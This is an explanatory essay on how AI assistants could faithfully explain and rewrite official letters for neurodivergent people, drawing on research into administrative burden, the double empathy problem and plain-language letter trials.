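# How AI assistants can carry messages faithfully between neurodivergent people and bureaucracies

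## Official letters and forms as a problem for neurodivergent people

Neurodivergent people have minds that work differently from most people's. The term covers autism, which involves differences in social communication, strong interests and a liking for routine; ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), which affects attention, impulses and the sense of time; dyslexia, which makes reading and spelling harder; and other conditions. People in the majority are called neurotypical, and a person's neurotype is their broad kind of mind. These terms belong to a movement that regards such differences as ordinary human variation. Viner, Yuill and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative interview study on quality of life and ageing experiences*, contrast this view with the older medical one, which treats autism as a set of deficits. In the newer view, part of the trouble comes from how society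 is organised.

Much of that organisation is paperwork. Institutions (public agencies, councils, courts, ombudsmen and large firms that decide cases by written rules) send letters and forms, and the written reply can determine whether someone gets money or treatment. Some neurodivergent people now give part of this work to an assistant, meaning a general AI chatbot or agent that reads and writes for its user. It runs on a language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The user pastes in a letter and asks what it means, or types a rough answer and asks for a better one. In both cases the assistant turns a source text into a rewrite, which may be clearer or more polite than the source but commit somebody to something they never said.

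Most research on neurodivergence and communication concerns autism, with much less on ADHD and dyslexia, and this does not reflect how common each condition is. *Identifying healthcare system barriers among parents of children with disabilities* (Gilboa, Vilnai-Yavetz and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates that 9.4% of children in Israel have ADHD and 1.1% have autism. Money Wellness, a British debt-advice firm, counted 6,328 telephone customers who identified as neurodivergent in the year to May 2026. They made 2,122 disclosures of ADHD, 2,054 of dyslexia and 1,039 of autism. These disclosures are a poor measure of prevalence, but they suggest that most neurodivergent people who struggle with bills and letters are not autistic.

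### Administrative burden

Scholars of public administration use the term "administrative burden" for the demands that official procedures place on people. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2015), in *Administrative burden*, divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the time and effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and what information the office needs. Compliance costs come from filling in the form, collecting evidence, making calls and meeting the deadline. Psychological costs include stigma, loss of control, frustration with steps that seem pointless, and the stress of not knowing the outcome. The paper also argues that governments often deliberately choose how much of this work falls on the citizen and how much on the state.

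Much of the evidence about neurodivergent people and official paperwork comes from one British benefit, Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra living costs of a long-term condition. A claim normally begins with a telephone call to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The applicant then has a month to return a form, 50 pages long on paper, about how their disability affects them. A health professional then assesses many applicants, and a decision letter follows. The process takes 15 weeks on average. Ministers were reviewing the benefit in late 2026, and Disability News Service's *Website offers evidence to counter untrue claims* (2026) reported hints that they might offer some claimants, particularly those with ADHD, services instead of cash.

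For *Understanding PIP Applicant Experiences* (2025), commissioned by DWP, researchers interviewed 40 applicants in England and Wales near the start of their claims, followed them through a WhatsApp diary, and interviewed 31 of them again later. All 40 said they had a mental health condition, were neurodivergent, or both. Some had autism or ADHD, but others had depression or post-traumatic stress and no stated neurodivergence, so findings about the whole group may reflect anxiety more than neurotype. Turff (2024), in *The Experience of the Welfare System for Autistic Benefit Applicants*, studied a narrower group in more depth, interviewing eight autistic women who had applied for PIP. Two of them chose to be interviewed by instant message.

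### Questions that have no clear answer

Sakura, one of the women Turff interviewed, got stuck on questions about whether she could do something, such as move a certain number of metres. Some days she could, and on others she could not do it at all, "so what do you write?" She also wondered whether the questions had a hidden meaning. Turff calls the women's situation a catch-22, because they had to describe their difficulties, including difficulties with communication, through a procedure that made no allowance for them. Another participant, Anna, told an assessor at her tribunal that she could not answer a question unless he made it more specific. He said it did not work that way, and her case on that point went unheard.

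A short answer can mislead an assessor even when the person finds the question easy. In April 2017 the National Autistic Society, the UK's leading autism charity, told a parliamentary committee about an assessor's home visit to an autistic man. The assessor asked whether he could cook, and he said yes. His mother tried to add that she supervised his cooking, and the assessor told her to stop speaking. The assessor also called him an "able young man" because he was studying for A-levels, the English school-leaving exams. The charity chose this case to make a point and it is nearly ten years old, but Turff's participants told similar stories. Several had what they called spiky profiles, strong in one area and weak in another, and felt that assessors used their strengths to dismiss their needs. Some neurodivergent applicants in the DWP study worried that an assessor might see only the result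 of masking, the habit of hiding neurodivergent traits to pass as neurotypical.

According to *Autistic adults have poorer quality healthcare and worse health*, autistic adults were 20–36% as likely as non-autistic adults to report that they could describe their symptoms, understand what a healthcare professional meant, or raise a concern without a prompt. These percentages compare the two groups and don't show what share of autistic adults can do these things. The study did not ask the professionals, so it doesn't show whether they understood their autistic patients any better than the patients understood them. Research on the double empathy problem, the thesis that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, examines that question.

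Some people put a lot of work into answering vague questions. In *I fit the category of the box*, autistic women and gender-diverse people described going through questionnaires item by item, checking their answers with relatives, and worrying that they might misrepresent themselves. One guessed that a neurotypical person would finish in ten minutes. These questionnaires were about autistic traits, not benefits. Still, a person who has weighed each word of an answer loses more when an assistant replaces those words with smoother ones.

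Not everyone finds the forms hard. Marie, another of Turff's eight participants, called the PIP form straightforward and compared it to the evidence logs she filled in at work. She and Anna were the only two working full-time when they applied. Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion, but practice with this kind of paperwork may matter as much as neurotype.

It is also unclear how much autistic people help with the wording. In August 2026 the MP Mohammad Yasin asked whether they routinely help to design, draft and test the department's standard letters. UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) gives the reply, which mentioned internal and external experts, and work with People First and Mencap on Easy Read. This format uses short sentences and pictures and is mainly for people with learning disabilities, which many autistic people do not have. The reply did not say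 whether autistic people are routinely involved.

### Telephones, deadlines and the same question twice

*Considering autistic patients in the era of telemedicine* cites a survey in which 62% of autistic adults had difficulty booking a doctor's appointment by telephone, compared with 16% of non-autistic respondents. It concludes that surgeries should offer other ways to book. *Autistic Adults' Experiences Seeking and Receiving Support for Mental Health* reports difficulties with remembering to ring during business hours and knowing how long to wait for a promised call back before chasing it. In *Primary care provision for young people with ADHD*, a supporter of a young person with ADHD described ringing at eight, ringing again at noon if the appointments had gone, and starting over the next morning.

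Benefits offices also rely on the telephone. Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust's *How to apply for PIP when you are autistic* tells readers to start a claim by calling, but adds that they can also apply by post or textphone. Claimants do not always hear about these alternatives, and one person in the charity's 2017 evidence wrote to ask for a form, never received it and had to phone. Jade, in Turff's study, has trouble processing speech but was assessed by telephone. A volunteer from an autism organisation typed out the assessor's questions for her and read her typed answers aloud to the assessor. Jade would have preferred to exchange messages directly, so that she could "communicate for myself". Some participants in the DWP study, however, were glad of a telephone assessment because they could stay at home and keep a relative beside them.

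Deadlines are another problem. The National Autistic Society reported that the time limit for returning the PIP form ran from the day the department sent it. One claimant received a form on 9 May 2014 that was dated 1 May and due on 15 May, and spent a bank holiday weekend waiting to ask for more time. The charity also complained that the department had refused to display the option of an extension more prominently. Even claimants who know about the option may find it hard to ask. One woman with anxiety told the DWP researchers that asking for extra time felt like begging, and that she feared someone was noting it down to use against her.

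Difficulties with forms differ between conditions, which matters when explaining a letter. In the same study, applicants with ADHD often said that they put the form off and then felt overwhelmed as the date approached. Autistic applicants often said that the uncertainty of long waits disrupted their routines and made it harder to plan. Applicants with ADHD may therefore need the deadline displayed prominently, and autistic applicants may need to know which dates are fixed and which are unknown, though the study did not test either idea.

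Repeated questions are another problem. Applicants at PIP assessments had to answer questions they had already answered on the form, and this was one of their main sources of anxiety. Some concluded that the assessor had not read the form, others that their first answers had been wrong, and others that the assessor hoped to catch them in a contradiction. A young man with ADHD and depression decided that filling in the form had been pointless. An office can have ordinary reasons for asking twice, such as checking whether a condition has changed. Parents can face the same repetition across several offices at once. Gilboa and colleagues point out that an Israeli family with a disabled child has no single point of contact, and must pursue treatment, schooling and benefits through a health fund, three ministries and the National Insurance Institute.

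### Who gets through

Many neurodivergent people give up on official paperwork. Viner and colleagues interviewed 16 autistic adults aged 40 or over in the UK and Luxembourg. Participants avoided forms, insurance and similar tasks, which one called the "paperwork of life", and sometimes delayed medical care as a result. Several relied on a husband or wife to do these tasks and dreaded what would happen if that person died. RNZ's *Neurodivergent man overwhelmed by Jobseeker admin comes off weekly support* (2025) describes a New Zealander with dyslexia and dyspraxia (a condition affecting coordination) who left an unemployment benefit because he could not keep up with the forms, job websites and weekly applications.

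Debt shows a similar pattern. The charity StepChange surveyed 278 neurodivergent people struggling with debt and interviewed 30 people with ADHD, autism or both for its report *Different minds, shared challenges* (2025). Of those surveyed, 97% said that their neurodivergence made debt harder to manage, yet 64% had not asked their creditors for help. Among those who sought debt advice, fewer than a third mentioned being neurodivergent. The survey had no neurotypical comparison group, and many neurotypical debtors also avoid their creditors. The low rate of disclosure is perhaps the more useful finding, since advisers can hardly adjust for a difficulty they do not know about.

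Help with claiming seems to make a difference. In *The Importance of Assistance for Disability Benefits Claiming*, Friskney et al. (2026) found that claimants who wanted help with a disability benefit claim but could not get it were markedly less likely to receive an award than those who had help. O'Flaherty et al. (2025) studied parents of disabled children in Australia and measured their "administrative capital", roughly their capacity to deal with public programmes. Parents with more of it were more likely to have a child in the national disability insurance scheme and had fewer unmet needs. It also accounted for part of the link between a family's social position and the support it obtained. Neither study is specifically about neurodivergent adults. Both report associations, and people who fail to find help may have weaker claims or harder lives in other respects. The case for an AI assistant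 still rests largely on this kind of evidence, together with the fact that advice is scarce and a chatbot is available at any hour. Yvonne, in Turff's study, approached an advice service that had no appointment before her form was due, so she sent it off without its help.

Neurodivergent people also face problems that clearer wording can't fix, such as high costs and long waits. *Unmet Needs and Service Priorities for ADHD in Australia* analysed 480 submissions to a Senate inquiry, most of them from people with ADHD, and found that each of these problems came up in 46% of submissions.

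### An invented case

The case below is invented. A neurodivergent adult receives a disability benefit, and the office that pays it sends a form about daily life. The covering letter reads:

> Return the form by 14 March. If we do not receive it, we may stop your payments. If you need more time, tell us before that date.

The user types a draft answer about food:

> I can cook pasta. About four days in seven I don't eat unless my sister phones. I told you this last year. Why are you asking again?

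An assistant might explain the letter to the user and turn the draft into something to send. Both tasks need a standard for judging the result.

### What makes a rewrite faithful

A rewrite is faithful when it rules out the same situations as its source, keeps the author's purpose and adds no claims.

The idea of ruling out situations comes from logic, and it is simpler than it sounds. A statement is informative because some states of the world would make it false. The user's second sentence rules out a life in which they eat every day without any prompting. It leaves open whether last week had three bad days or five. Call the set of situations that the source allows *S*, and the set that the rewrite allows *R*. On this first condition a faithful rewrite has *R* = *S*, and there are several ways to miss:

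- "I sometimes don't eat unless my sister phones" makes *R* larger than *S*. One bad day a month would now fit, and the claim has become weaker.
- "Four days in seven I don't eat unless my sister phones" makes *R* smaller. The word "about" has gone, and a week with three bad days now makes the user look inaccurate.
- "I don't eat four days a week" shifts *R* sideways. It rules out a week in which the sister phones every day and the user eats every day, which the draft allows, and it drops the fact that a phone call helps.

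Official letters also contain instructions and warnings, which are neither true nor false. The same test works for these if one asks what would count as obeying the instruction or carrying out the warning. A form sent back on 15 March does not comply with "by 14 March". "We may stop your payments" leaves the office free to stop them or not, whereas "we will stop your payments" does not. A text's commitments are everything it binds its author to in this way, including how certain, how often, how much, who must act and by when. They often depend on a qualifier, a word or phrase such as "may", "about" or "on most days" that limits a claim. In the invented letter, the form is due by 14 March, but the user must ask for more time before that date, so the last day to ask is the 13th. The letter also leaves unclear whether a form posted on the 14th meets the deadline, because "return" and "receive"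 are different events and the form would arrive later. A faithful explanation would tell the user that this is unclear.

For statements of fact, the ban on added claims already follows, since an extra claim rules out extra situations. We state it separately because a letter can commit its author in other ways. For example, "I apologise for any confusion" adds no facts about the user's eating, but it makes the user apologise for something that may have been the office's fault.

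Purpose is harder to identify, because a question's wording and literal meaning can be clear when its purpose is not. *How healthcare systems are experienced by autistic adults in the United Kingdom* gives the example of an eye test, in which opticians ask whether the patient can see a difference between two lenses. The optician is trying to reach the point where there is no difference, but nobody had told the patient that. The patient kept looking for a difference that was not there, and found it very stressful.

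The user who writes "Why are you asking again?" in the invented draft may want to know the reason, but they may equally be complaining, pointing the office to last year's file, or worrying that last year's answer was wrong. These purposes call for different letters, and turning the question into a formal complaint could start a procedure the user never wanted. The assistant cannot tell the purpose from the words alone, so it has to find out what the user means.

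"I can cook pasta" has the opposite problem. Its meaning is clear, but an official may infer that the user manages meals, as the assessor did with the man who said he could cook. An assistant might cut the sentence to help, but that would remove a true statement the user chose to make, and *R* would grow to include people who cannot cook at all. Joining the first two sentences with "but" is a less drastic change. It rules out nothing new and steers the reader away from the wrong inference, provided the user meant a contrast.

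Taken literally, *R* = *S* is too strict for everyday use. "On just over half of days" is not exactly "about four days in seven", and any summary leaves something out. A workable test is whether the difference could change what the office decides or what the user has to do. "Just over half of days" will usually pass, but leaving out the sister's phone calls will not, since the office may be trying to find out whether the user needs prompting to eat.

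## The double empathy problem and its experimental tests

For a long time psychologists saw little reason to ask how well other people understand autistic people, because they usually placed the difficulty in the autistic person. They described it as a weakness in "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel and so predict their actions. Milton, Waldock and Keates (2023), in *Autism and the ‘double empathy problem’*, call this perhaps the dominant cognitive theory of autism. In the version they attribute to the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, autistic people have trouble inferring what is in someone's mind, but can feel for that person once they know the situation.

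Damian Milton, an autistic British sociologist, proposed a different explanation in 2012, which he called the double empathy problem. He argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and that psychologists had considered only the misunderstanding by autistic people.

### Milton's argument

Milton (2012), in *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, makes the case for the double empathy problem in five pages of theory, without an experiment. He starts from the claim, shared with sociologists such as Harold Garfinkel, that people create the meaning of a social situation between them as they go along. Psychologists often write instead as though each situation came with unspoken rules that a competent person can read off. On Milton's view, apparent skill at reading others is partly a habit of assuming that one understands them.

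The habit works well enough between people who experience the world in similar ways. When a neurotypical person applies it to an autistic one, Milton writes, the guesses are often "wildly inaccurate", and the autistic person may find them intrusive, especially if the neurotypical person ignores their protests. Autistic people also often lack insight into neurotypical thinking. Since both lack insight, Milton locates the failure in the exchange between them. He defines the problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which grows as their outlooks diverge. In principle, any two people can have it, whether or not one of them is autistic.

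These breakdowns do not affect both sides equally, however. A neurotypical person rarely experiences one and finds it strange, whereas for an autistic person they are an everyday and often traumatic experience. Autistic people also have to learn how the majority thinks to get by, while neurotypical people have no comparable need unless someone close to them is autistic. Milton therefore suspects that many autistic people understand neurotypical society better than it understands them. He also describes an imbalance of power, in which someone who regards their own manner as normal can settle an awkward exchange by deciding that something is wrong with the other person. Doing so restores their own confidence and puts the blame on the other person.

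Milton and his co-authors later argued that if the deficit account were true, non-autistic people would have no trouble understanding autistic behaviour. That doesn't follow, because a person can have good social insight in general and still find certain faces or phrases hard to read. Comparing pairs of people gives a better test. If the deficit account is right, autistic pairs should communicate worst, non-autistic pairs best, and mixed pairs in between. If the trouble comes from a mismatch, mixed pairs should do worst, and autistic pairs should do about as well as non-autistic pairs.

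### Passing a story along a chain

A diffusion chain is a controlled version of the party game Telephone. An experimenter tells a short story to one person, who rehearses it alone and then tells it to a second person. The second tells a third, and so on, while everyone else waits in separate rooms. The researchers film each telling and count how many of the original details remain.

Catherine Crompton, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, and her colleagues used this method in a 2020 study. They put 72 adults into three autistic chains, three non-autistic chains, and three that alternated between the two, with eight people in each. The autistic chains preserved the story as well as the non-autistic ones did, but the mixed chains lost detail faster. Participants also reported better rapport with people of their own neurotype. The mismatch account predicts these results, which the deficit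 account can't easily explain.

Nine chains is a small sample, though, with only three of each kind. Results within a chain are not independent, because each person can pass on only what the previous person remembered. One forgetful participant near the start worsens the results of everyone later in that chain, which could noticeably lower the average for the three mixed chains. Crompton's team later reanalysed the 2020 data with the chain as the unit and still found a large effect, but three chains of each kind are too few to estimate well how much chains vary.

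The team then ran a much bigger test, reported in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025). It was a registered report, so the journal accepted the design before the researchers collected any data. The study put 311 adults, 154 of them autistic, into 54 chains of up to six people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. Each chain passed on a surreal story and an account of some obscure scientific facts, with 30 details in each. The researchers predicted that the mixed chains would again lose more details.

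The number of details fell steeply from person to person in all the chains, and the type of chain made no significant difference for either passage. A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so the team also compared statistical models with and without chain type. The story data were about eight times as probable under the model without chain type, and the factual data were 125 times as probable. This is positive evidence against a difference, and fairly strong evidence for the factual passage. However, autistic chains lost details from the story somewhat faster than non-autistic ones. The effect was small and only just significant, and the researchers had not predicted it.

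The 2020 finding that more information is lost in chains mixing autistic and non-autistic people did not replicate. The finding that autistic people pass information to each other about as accurately as non-autistic people do held up, and it still counts against a general communication deficit in autism.

*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025), a companion experiment, replaced the story with a puzzle toy. The first person in each chain watched a video of someone twisting a string of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog, practised for a minute and then demonstrated the shape to the next person. The researchers counted how many wedges ended up in the right place. Among 310 adults, mixed chains did no worse than the others. This is weaker confirmation than a separate sample would give, because the two studies almost certainly tested the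 same people on different tasks. They used the same three sites over roughly the same period, and their autistic groups have the same size, average age and mix of genders.

Crompton and colleagues attribute the failed replication mainly to a more varied sample. The participants differed more in age, ethnicity and IQ than those of 2020, and some identified as autistic without a clinical diagnosis. These other differences between partners may have obscured the effect of neurotype. The participants were also younger, and younger autistic people may mask more, which could ease an exchange with a non-autistic stranger but later harm their mental health, though the study did not measure masking. Crompton's team also suggest that retelling a passage in one direction may be too orderly to reproduce the difficulties of real conversation. Wilks and colleagues add that neurotype may matter less when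 a task depends less on words, but this cannot explain why the participants, who seem to be the same people, showed no loss on the verbal tasks either.

Ordinary differences between people may have hidden the effect of neurotype. But if they can hide it this thoroughly, the effect is probably small in everyday mixed groups. A simpler explanation, which fits the data at least as well, is that the 2020 result was partly luck.

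Tasks done in pairs have not supported the prediction either. In the task most like correspondence, Geelhand, Papastamou and colleagues (2024) had 67 pairs of adults arrange abstract pictures, with one partner giving directions and the other following them. Each pair did this once by voice and once by typed chat, and nobody knew their partner's neurotype. Pairs with at least one autistic member took longer than non-autistic pairs, whether or not their neurotypes matched. In mixed pairs, autistic directors used more words than non-autistic directors, in both speech and chat. The extra words might reflect care, or uncertainty about what the partner had understood. The preprint *Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match* bases the finding in its title on 62 adults who each did a similar task twice, once with a partner of their own neurotype and once with a partner of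 the other.

### Misjudging the other person

Counting the details that survive in a message would not show whether the reader misjudged the person who wrote it. An official could take in every fact in the invented draft about meals and still read "Why are you asking again?" as insolence. Crompton and colleagues note that many autistic people communicate in a direct, literal way that non-autistic people sometimes take as rude and other autistic people often welcome.

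The evidence that non-autistic people misjudge autistic people is stronger than the evidence that information is lost between them. Milton and colleagues describe an experiment in which non-autistic viewers watched recordings of people reacting to something and tried to guess what had happened. The viewers did worse when the person was autistic, except when the event was a joke. In other studies Milton and colleagues review, non-autistic people who saw short recordings rated autistic people less favourably and were less keen to spend time with them. In *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), members of the general population tried to follow the emotions of people recounting events from their lives, and found autistic narrators significantly harder to follow. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues,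 2023), 102 non-autistic students watched recorded conversations and tended to rate non-autistic speakers highest.

Milton and colleagues cite a study of autistic people and their family members in which both were fairly accurate about how the other saw them. When asked why misunderstandings arose, the relatives tended to point to the autistic person's impairment, while the autistic participants considered both people's roles.

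How well autistic people read others is less clear, and the two most direct recent tests disagree. For *Mutual (Mis)Understanding*, researchers asked 106 adults to infer the thoughts of people filmed in conversation. The autistic participants were less accurate overall, and no better with autistic people than with anyone else, which fits the old deficit account better than Milton's. Yonat Rum's team asked hundreds of people to rate continuously what a storyteller was feeling, and compared the ratings with the storyteller's own. Steigman (2026) reports in *When We Misread Autistic People* that autistic and non-autistic raters were about equally accurate, though the non-autistic raters considered themselves more empathic. The autistic raters may have had a slight advantage with autistic storytellers. The difference in tasks may partly explain the conflict, since one study had participants put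 someone's thoughts into words and the other had them adjust a rating. Whether autistic and non-autistic people misjudge each other to a similar degree remains unsettled.

If people misjudge autistic strangers, telling them that the stranger is autistic might help. The registered report tested this by telling about two-thirds of its participants whether their chain was autistic, non-autistic or mixed. Knowing this improved rapport. On a 500-point scale, informed listeners scored about 20 points higher and informed speakers about 18 points higher, though the speakers' difference fell just short of statistical significance. Knowing made little difference to how much of the passage participants passed on.

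A warmer feeling may not change what people do, either. Milton and colleagues describe a maze game in which players believed their online partner was human, but it was a computer program. The experimenters presented the partner as autistic, as dyslexic or with no label. Players rated the partner labelled autistic as more intelligent and less helpful. They also believed they were giving it more help, but their behaviour did not show that they were.

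### The dispute over the theory

Charities, clinicians and trainers took up Milton's idea well before most of these results existed. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah published the first major critique of it, *The double empathy problem*, in 2024. They accept that research on the idea could improve the understanding of social difficulties, but call the idea a striking example of a "weak derivation chain". A derivation chain is the series of steps from a concept to a measure, a prediction and finally data, and none of the later steps can be reliable if the concept is vague.

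Livingston and colleagues object that the concept has "empathy" in its name but no recognised definition of empathy behind it. Studies have tested it with counts of story details, times on picture puzzles, ratings of rapport and guesses about emotions. These may measure quite different abilities, and a result about one need not apply to another. Livingston and colleagues therefore advise against using the research in applied settings such as clinics until the theory improves. They do accept the evidence that non-autistic people have difficulty empathising with autistic people.

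Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the critics apply a double standard. One review found 31 concepts of empathy in autism research, so the deficit account rests on a concept just as loose as the one they criticize. Its measurements are also problematic, because a questionnaire that treats eye contact or a conventional facial expression as a sign of empathy may in effect be testing for autism. Both points are fair, but they weaken the deficit account more than they support the double empathy hypothesis.

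Bollen and van Grunsven also defend the theory against evidence that autistic people sometimes misunderstand each other. They argue that autistic people grow up among neurotypical people and absorb their norms, so they may mask even in one another's company. This may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because smooth communication between autistic people supports it and poor communication does not count against it. Bollen and van Grunsven would answer that experiments are not the only evidence, and they give weight to autistic people's own accounts of conversation that flows easily with other autistic people. Such accounts are good evidence of comfort and belonging but weaker evidence of accuracy, because people can feel understood when they are not.

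Their last argument is ethical. The belief that autistic people lack empathy has helped justify treating them as less than fully human, and has supported harmful therapies. If the two hypotheses have equally weak foundations, they say, researchers should prefer the one that does less harm. This is a reasonable way to choose a working assumption about how to treat people, but it cannot show whether a particular message will be misunderstood.

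Milton responded in a 2026 keynote to the International Society for Autism Research. According to *Double Empathy On Stage*, from Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, he said the idea came from sociological theory, not psychological science, and agreed that it needs refining. This is a good defence of the 2012 paper, which made no prediction about story details. It is a weaker defence of later work, because in 2023 Milton and his co-authors presented the 2020 chain study as part of a growing body of experimental support. If the theory gained support from that study, it should lose some when a larger version fails.

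### From conversation to correspondence

The participants in the chains were paid volunteers of equal standing who met face to face, had nothing at stake, and could react to one another as they talked. A benefits office writes to someone its staff may never meet, decides in advance what counts as an answer, and can stop that person's payments. Listeners in the chains also had to rely on memory, whereas an official can reread a letter. Even if the 2020 result had held up, it would have been weak evidence about letters, and its failure to hold up does not show that letters work well.

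Official procedures often lose information for reasons unrelated to memory. Sakura, the benefit applicant who could walk a given distance on some days and not on others, had a true answer that did not fit the question. A neurotypical person with a fluctuating illness would have the same trouble, so not every failure between an autistic person and an office is a case of double empathy. An office has no neurotype, and some of its staff may be autistic or dyslexic, but it does have standard questions and expectations about how a credible claimant sounds. *All the workplace is a stage*, a 2026 paper about employment, argues that neurotypical norms can remain the standard even between two neurodivergent people, because both fear the penalty for breaking them. If the same holds in a benefits office, an autistic caseworker following a script could misread an autistic claimant as easily as a non-autistic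 colleague would.

Milton's remarks about power therefore apply to institutions better than the experiments do. When the assessor at Anna's tribunal would not make his question more specific, she was left to deal with the gap in understanding. Claimants have every reason to learn how officials think, but officials can manage without doing the same. An assistant that rewrites only the claimant's words does not change this imbalance.

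Writing removes some sources of misjudgement. *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations Among Autistic–Autistic, Non-Autistic–Non-Autistic, and Mixed-Neurotype Adult Pairs* found longer gaps between speakers in mixed pairs, and a letter has no such pauses to misinterpret. Milton and colleagues also mention a study suggesting that people may form a favourable first impression of an autistic person from text but not from video. Some autistic claimants might therefore be judged more fairly in writing than in a telephone assessment, though deciding a claim is very different from forming a first impression. The wording can still count against them. Autistic directors wrote differently from non-autistic ones in Geelhand's typed chat, and a language model may judge such differences harshly too. *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues,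 2025) found that models portrayed autistic communication as rigid and unempathetic.

The finding on disclosure is also hard to apply to a letter. In the chains, a researcher told both partners about the group's neurotype before a short, friendly task. A claimant who writes "I am autistic" is telling a stranger, who may treat this as evidence for the claim, as a reason to change the procedure, or as irrelevant. We can't predict which from a few extra points of rapport.

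The samples also limit these findings. Participants in the registered report spoke English at a native level, and their average IQ was 118 in the autistic group and 111 in the other. People with a learning disability, and those who do not communicate by speech, might have given different results. The chain studies also did not compare people with ADHD or dyslexia with anyone else. Someone with ADHD who misses a deadline in the fourth paragraph of a letter may have had trouble finding the date rather than understanding the sender.

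## What trials of plain language in official letters found

Plain language means wording and layout that let the intended readers find, understand and use what they need. Several governments have tested it by randomly assigning people to receive different versions of a letter and comparing what they did. These trials sampled taxpayers, students and the general public, so they give only indirect evidence about neurodivergent readers.

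A rewrite can change the vocabulary and sentence length, the layout, the tone, and the amount of information. Most trials change more than one of these at once, so it is hard to tell which change produced the result. Knowing the name of the format used doesn't help much in identifying what changed. For *Easy Read… Easy English… Plain Language?* (2025), Meltzer, Barnes and Wehbe interviewed 12 senior staff at Australian organisations that produce simplified information, and found that the three formats overlap. The producers chose the reading level and images partly by imagining how their audience would use the information.

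### Letters about unclaimed money

The Earned Income Tax Credit is a US payment for working people on low to moderate incomes, and about a quarter of those eligible do not claim it. *Improving Take-Up of Tax Benefits in the United States*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, describes an experiment that Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli ran with the US tax authority. In the experiment, 35,050 Californian taxpayers who had not responded to a first notice about the credit received a second one, with a worksheet for checking whether they qualified.

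The simple notice and worksheet together had a 23% response rate. The rate was 17% with a more complex notice and 19% with a more complex worksheet. The simpler versions differed in both content and appearance, so the higher response rate can't be attributed to wording alone.

Some versions of the notice added information. Stating how much money the person could expect raised the response to 31%, a bigger gain than simplification had produced. Stating how long the paperwork would take made no difference, and neither did a promise that mistakes would carry no penalty. A line saying that four in five people claim the credit cut the response by 18% compared with the simple notice. The researchers suggest that this line may have made the notice more complex, but stating the sum of money also made the notice longer, so relevance probably matters more than length.

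Cal Grants pay college fees for low-income Californian students with good school results. J-PAL's *The Impact of Improved Communication on Cal-Grant Take-Up Rates* reports that a simplified award letter raised online registration by 5.5 percentage points in 2017–18, compared with the usual letter. Adding a sentence that told students they belonged in college increased the gain to 6.8 points. The next year, a letter with that sentence and a personal table of estimated college costs raised registration by 3.0 points compared with the simplified letter. It also moved some students towards community colleges, which were often the cheapest choice. Although more students registered, none of these letters increased the share who eventually took the grant.

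In other cases the wording hardly mattered. *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2025) reports four field experiments with 542,804 participants from low-income households in California. Many had no income from the previous year and risked missing the Child Tax Credit and pandemic stimulus payments. Light-touch outreach raised take-up by between 0.14 and 2 percentage points, whatever the message, timing or channel. Because so few people claimed without outreach, this was a relative increase of 150% to more than 500%. The people in the tax-credit experiment had already received one notice, which may be why wording made more difference there.

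All these trials measured what people did, which is a poor guide to what they understood. To respond to a letter, a person has to open it, believe it, decide that the request is worth the trouble and manage to comply. Understanding helps with most of this, but a person can comply by copying what a relative did, or understand an offer and turn it down. If the office in the invented case sent a more alarming letter about the form due on 14 March, more forms might come back on time, but the office would still not know whether recipients had realised that they could ask for an extension.

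### Tests of understanding

Other trials asked readers questions about the text. In *Helping governments communicate more effectively*, the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy, describes rewriting letters that tell people in Nevada whether they qualify for unemployment benefit. One person who read the original letter could not tell whether they had been awarded the benefit. The team wrote three new versions, each building on the last. "Simple" followed plain-language guidelines for the content, "Design" added plain-language design features, and "Tone" added friendly and encouraging language. The team then showed 2,009 people who resembled the state's claimants either the original letter or one of the new versions.

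All three new letters improved comprehension by similar amounts. The simple one did best, with a gain of nearly 5 percentage points. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the first round of changes and that extra design and friendliness added nothing measurable, though they may have done no harm. The test does not fully separate wording from layout, because the simple letter already had bullet points, which one reader said caught their eye. The consultancy also suggested that better comprehension might save the state 12,500 telephone calls a year, but it did not measure calls.

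The same project tested how well 2,250 participants could find information on the benefit's homepage. Only 2% completed all three search tasks on the original page, compared with 27% on the most thoroughly redesigned one. Even on that page, nearly three-quarters of people missed at least one answer. The results don't show how readers with ADHD fared.

*The Readability Study* (2024) varied only reading level, whereas most trials change other things too. Researchers wrote information about sciatica and knee arthritis at US school grades 8, 10, 12 and 14, and gave one version to each of 2,235 Australian adults. Average knowledge scores were 9.0, 9.1, 8.9 and 9.1. Readers did not find the lower-grade versions significantly easier, and the 28% with low health literacy gained no more from them than anyone else. The study set its grades with a readability formula. These formulas measure surface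 features such as long words and sentence length, and can't detect whether the main point is buried or a condition is missing. Asking an assistant to put a letter "at grade 8 level" may therefore do little unless the assistant also reorganises the content.

Cutting the length does not reliably help either. *A randomized controlled trial to test the effect of simplified guidance* compared official COVID-19 guidance with two much shorter versions, one of which had visual aids. Readers of the original answered an average of 4.27 out of six questions correctly, compared with 4.20 for the simplified version and 4.13 for the version with visuals. The differences were not significant until the researchers adjusted for demographics, after which the version with visuals scored slightly lower than the original. The original was about two and a half times as long, but people spent only about 30% longer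 on it, so they may have skimmed it.

### The formality effect

*The Formality Effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2023) found that formal government letters were better at getting recipients to act than letters with colour, pictures and a friendly voice, contrary to what many people who write such letters believe. The paper reports six US studies with 67,632 participants in total. Linos and colleagues also showed the letters from their three field experiments to 351 researchers and practitioners. For each pair of letters, more than 84% wrongly predicted that the informal one would work better.

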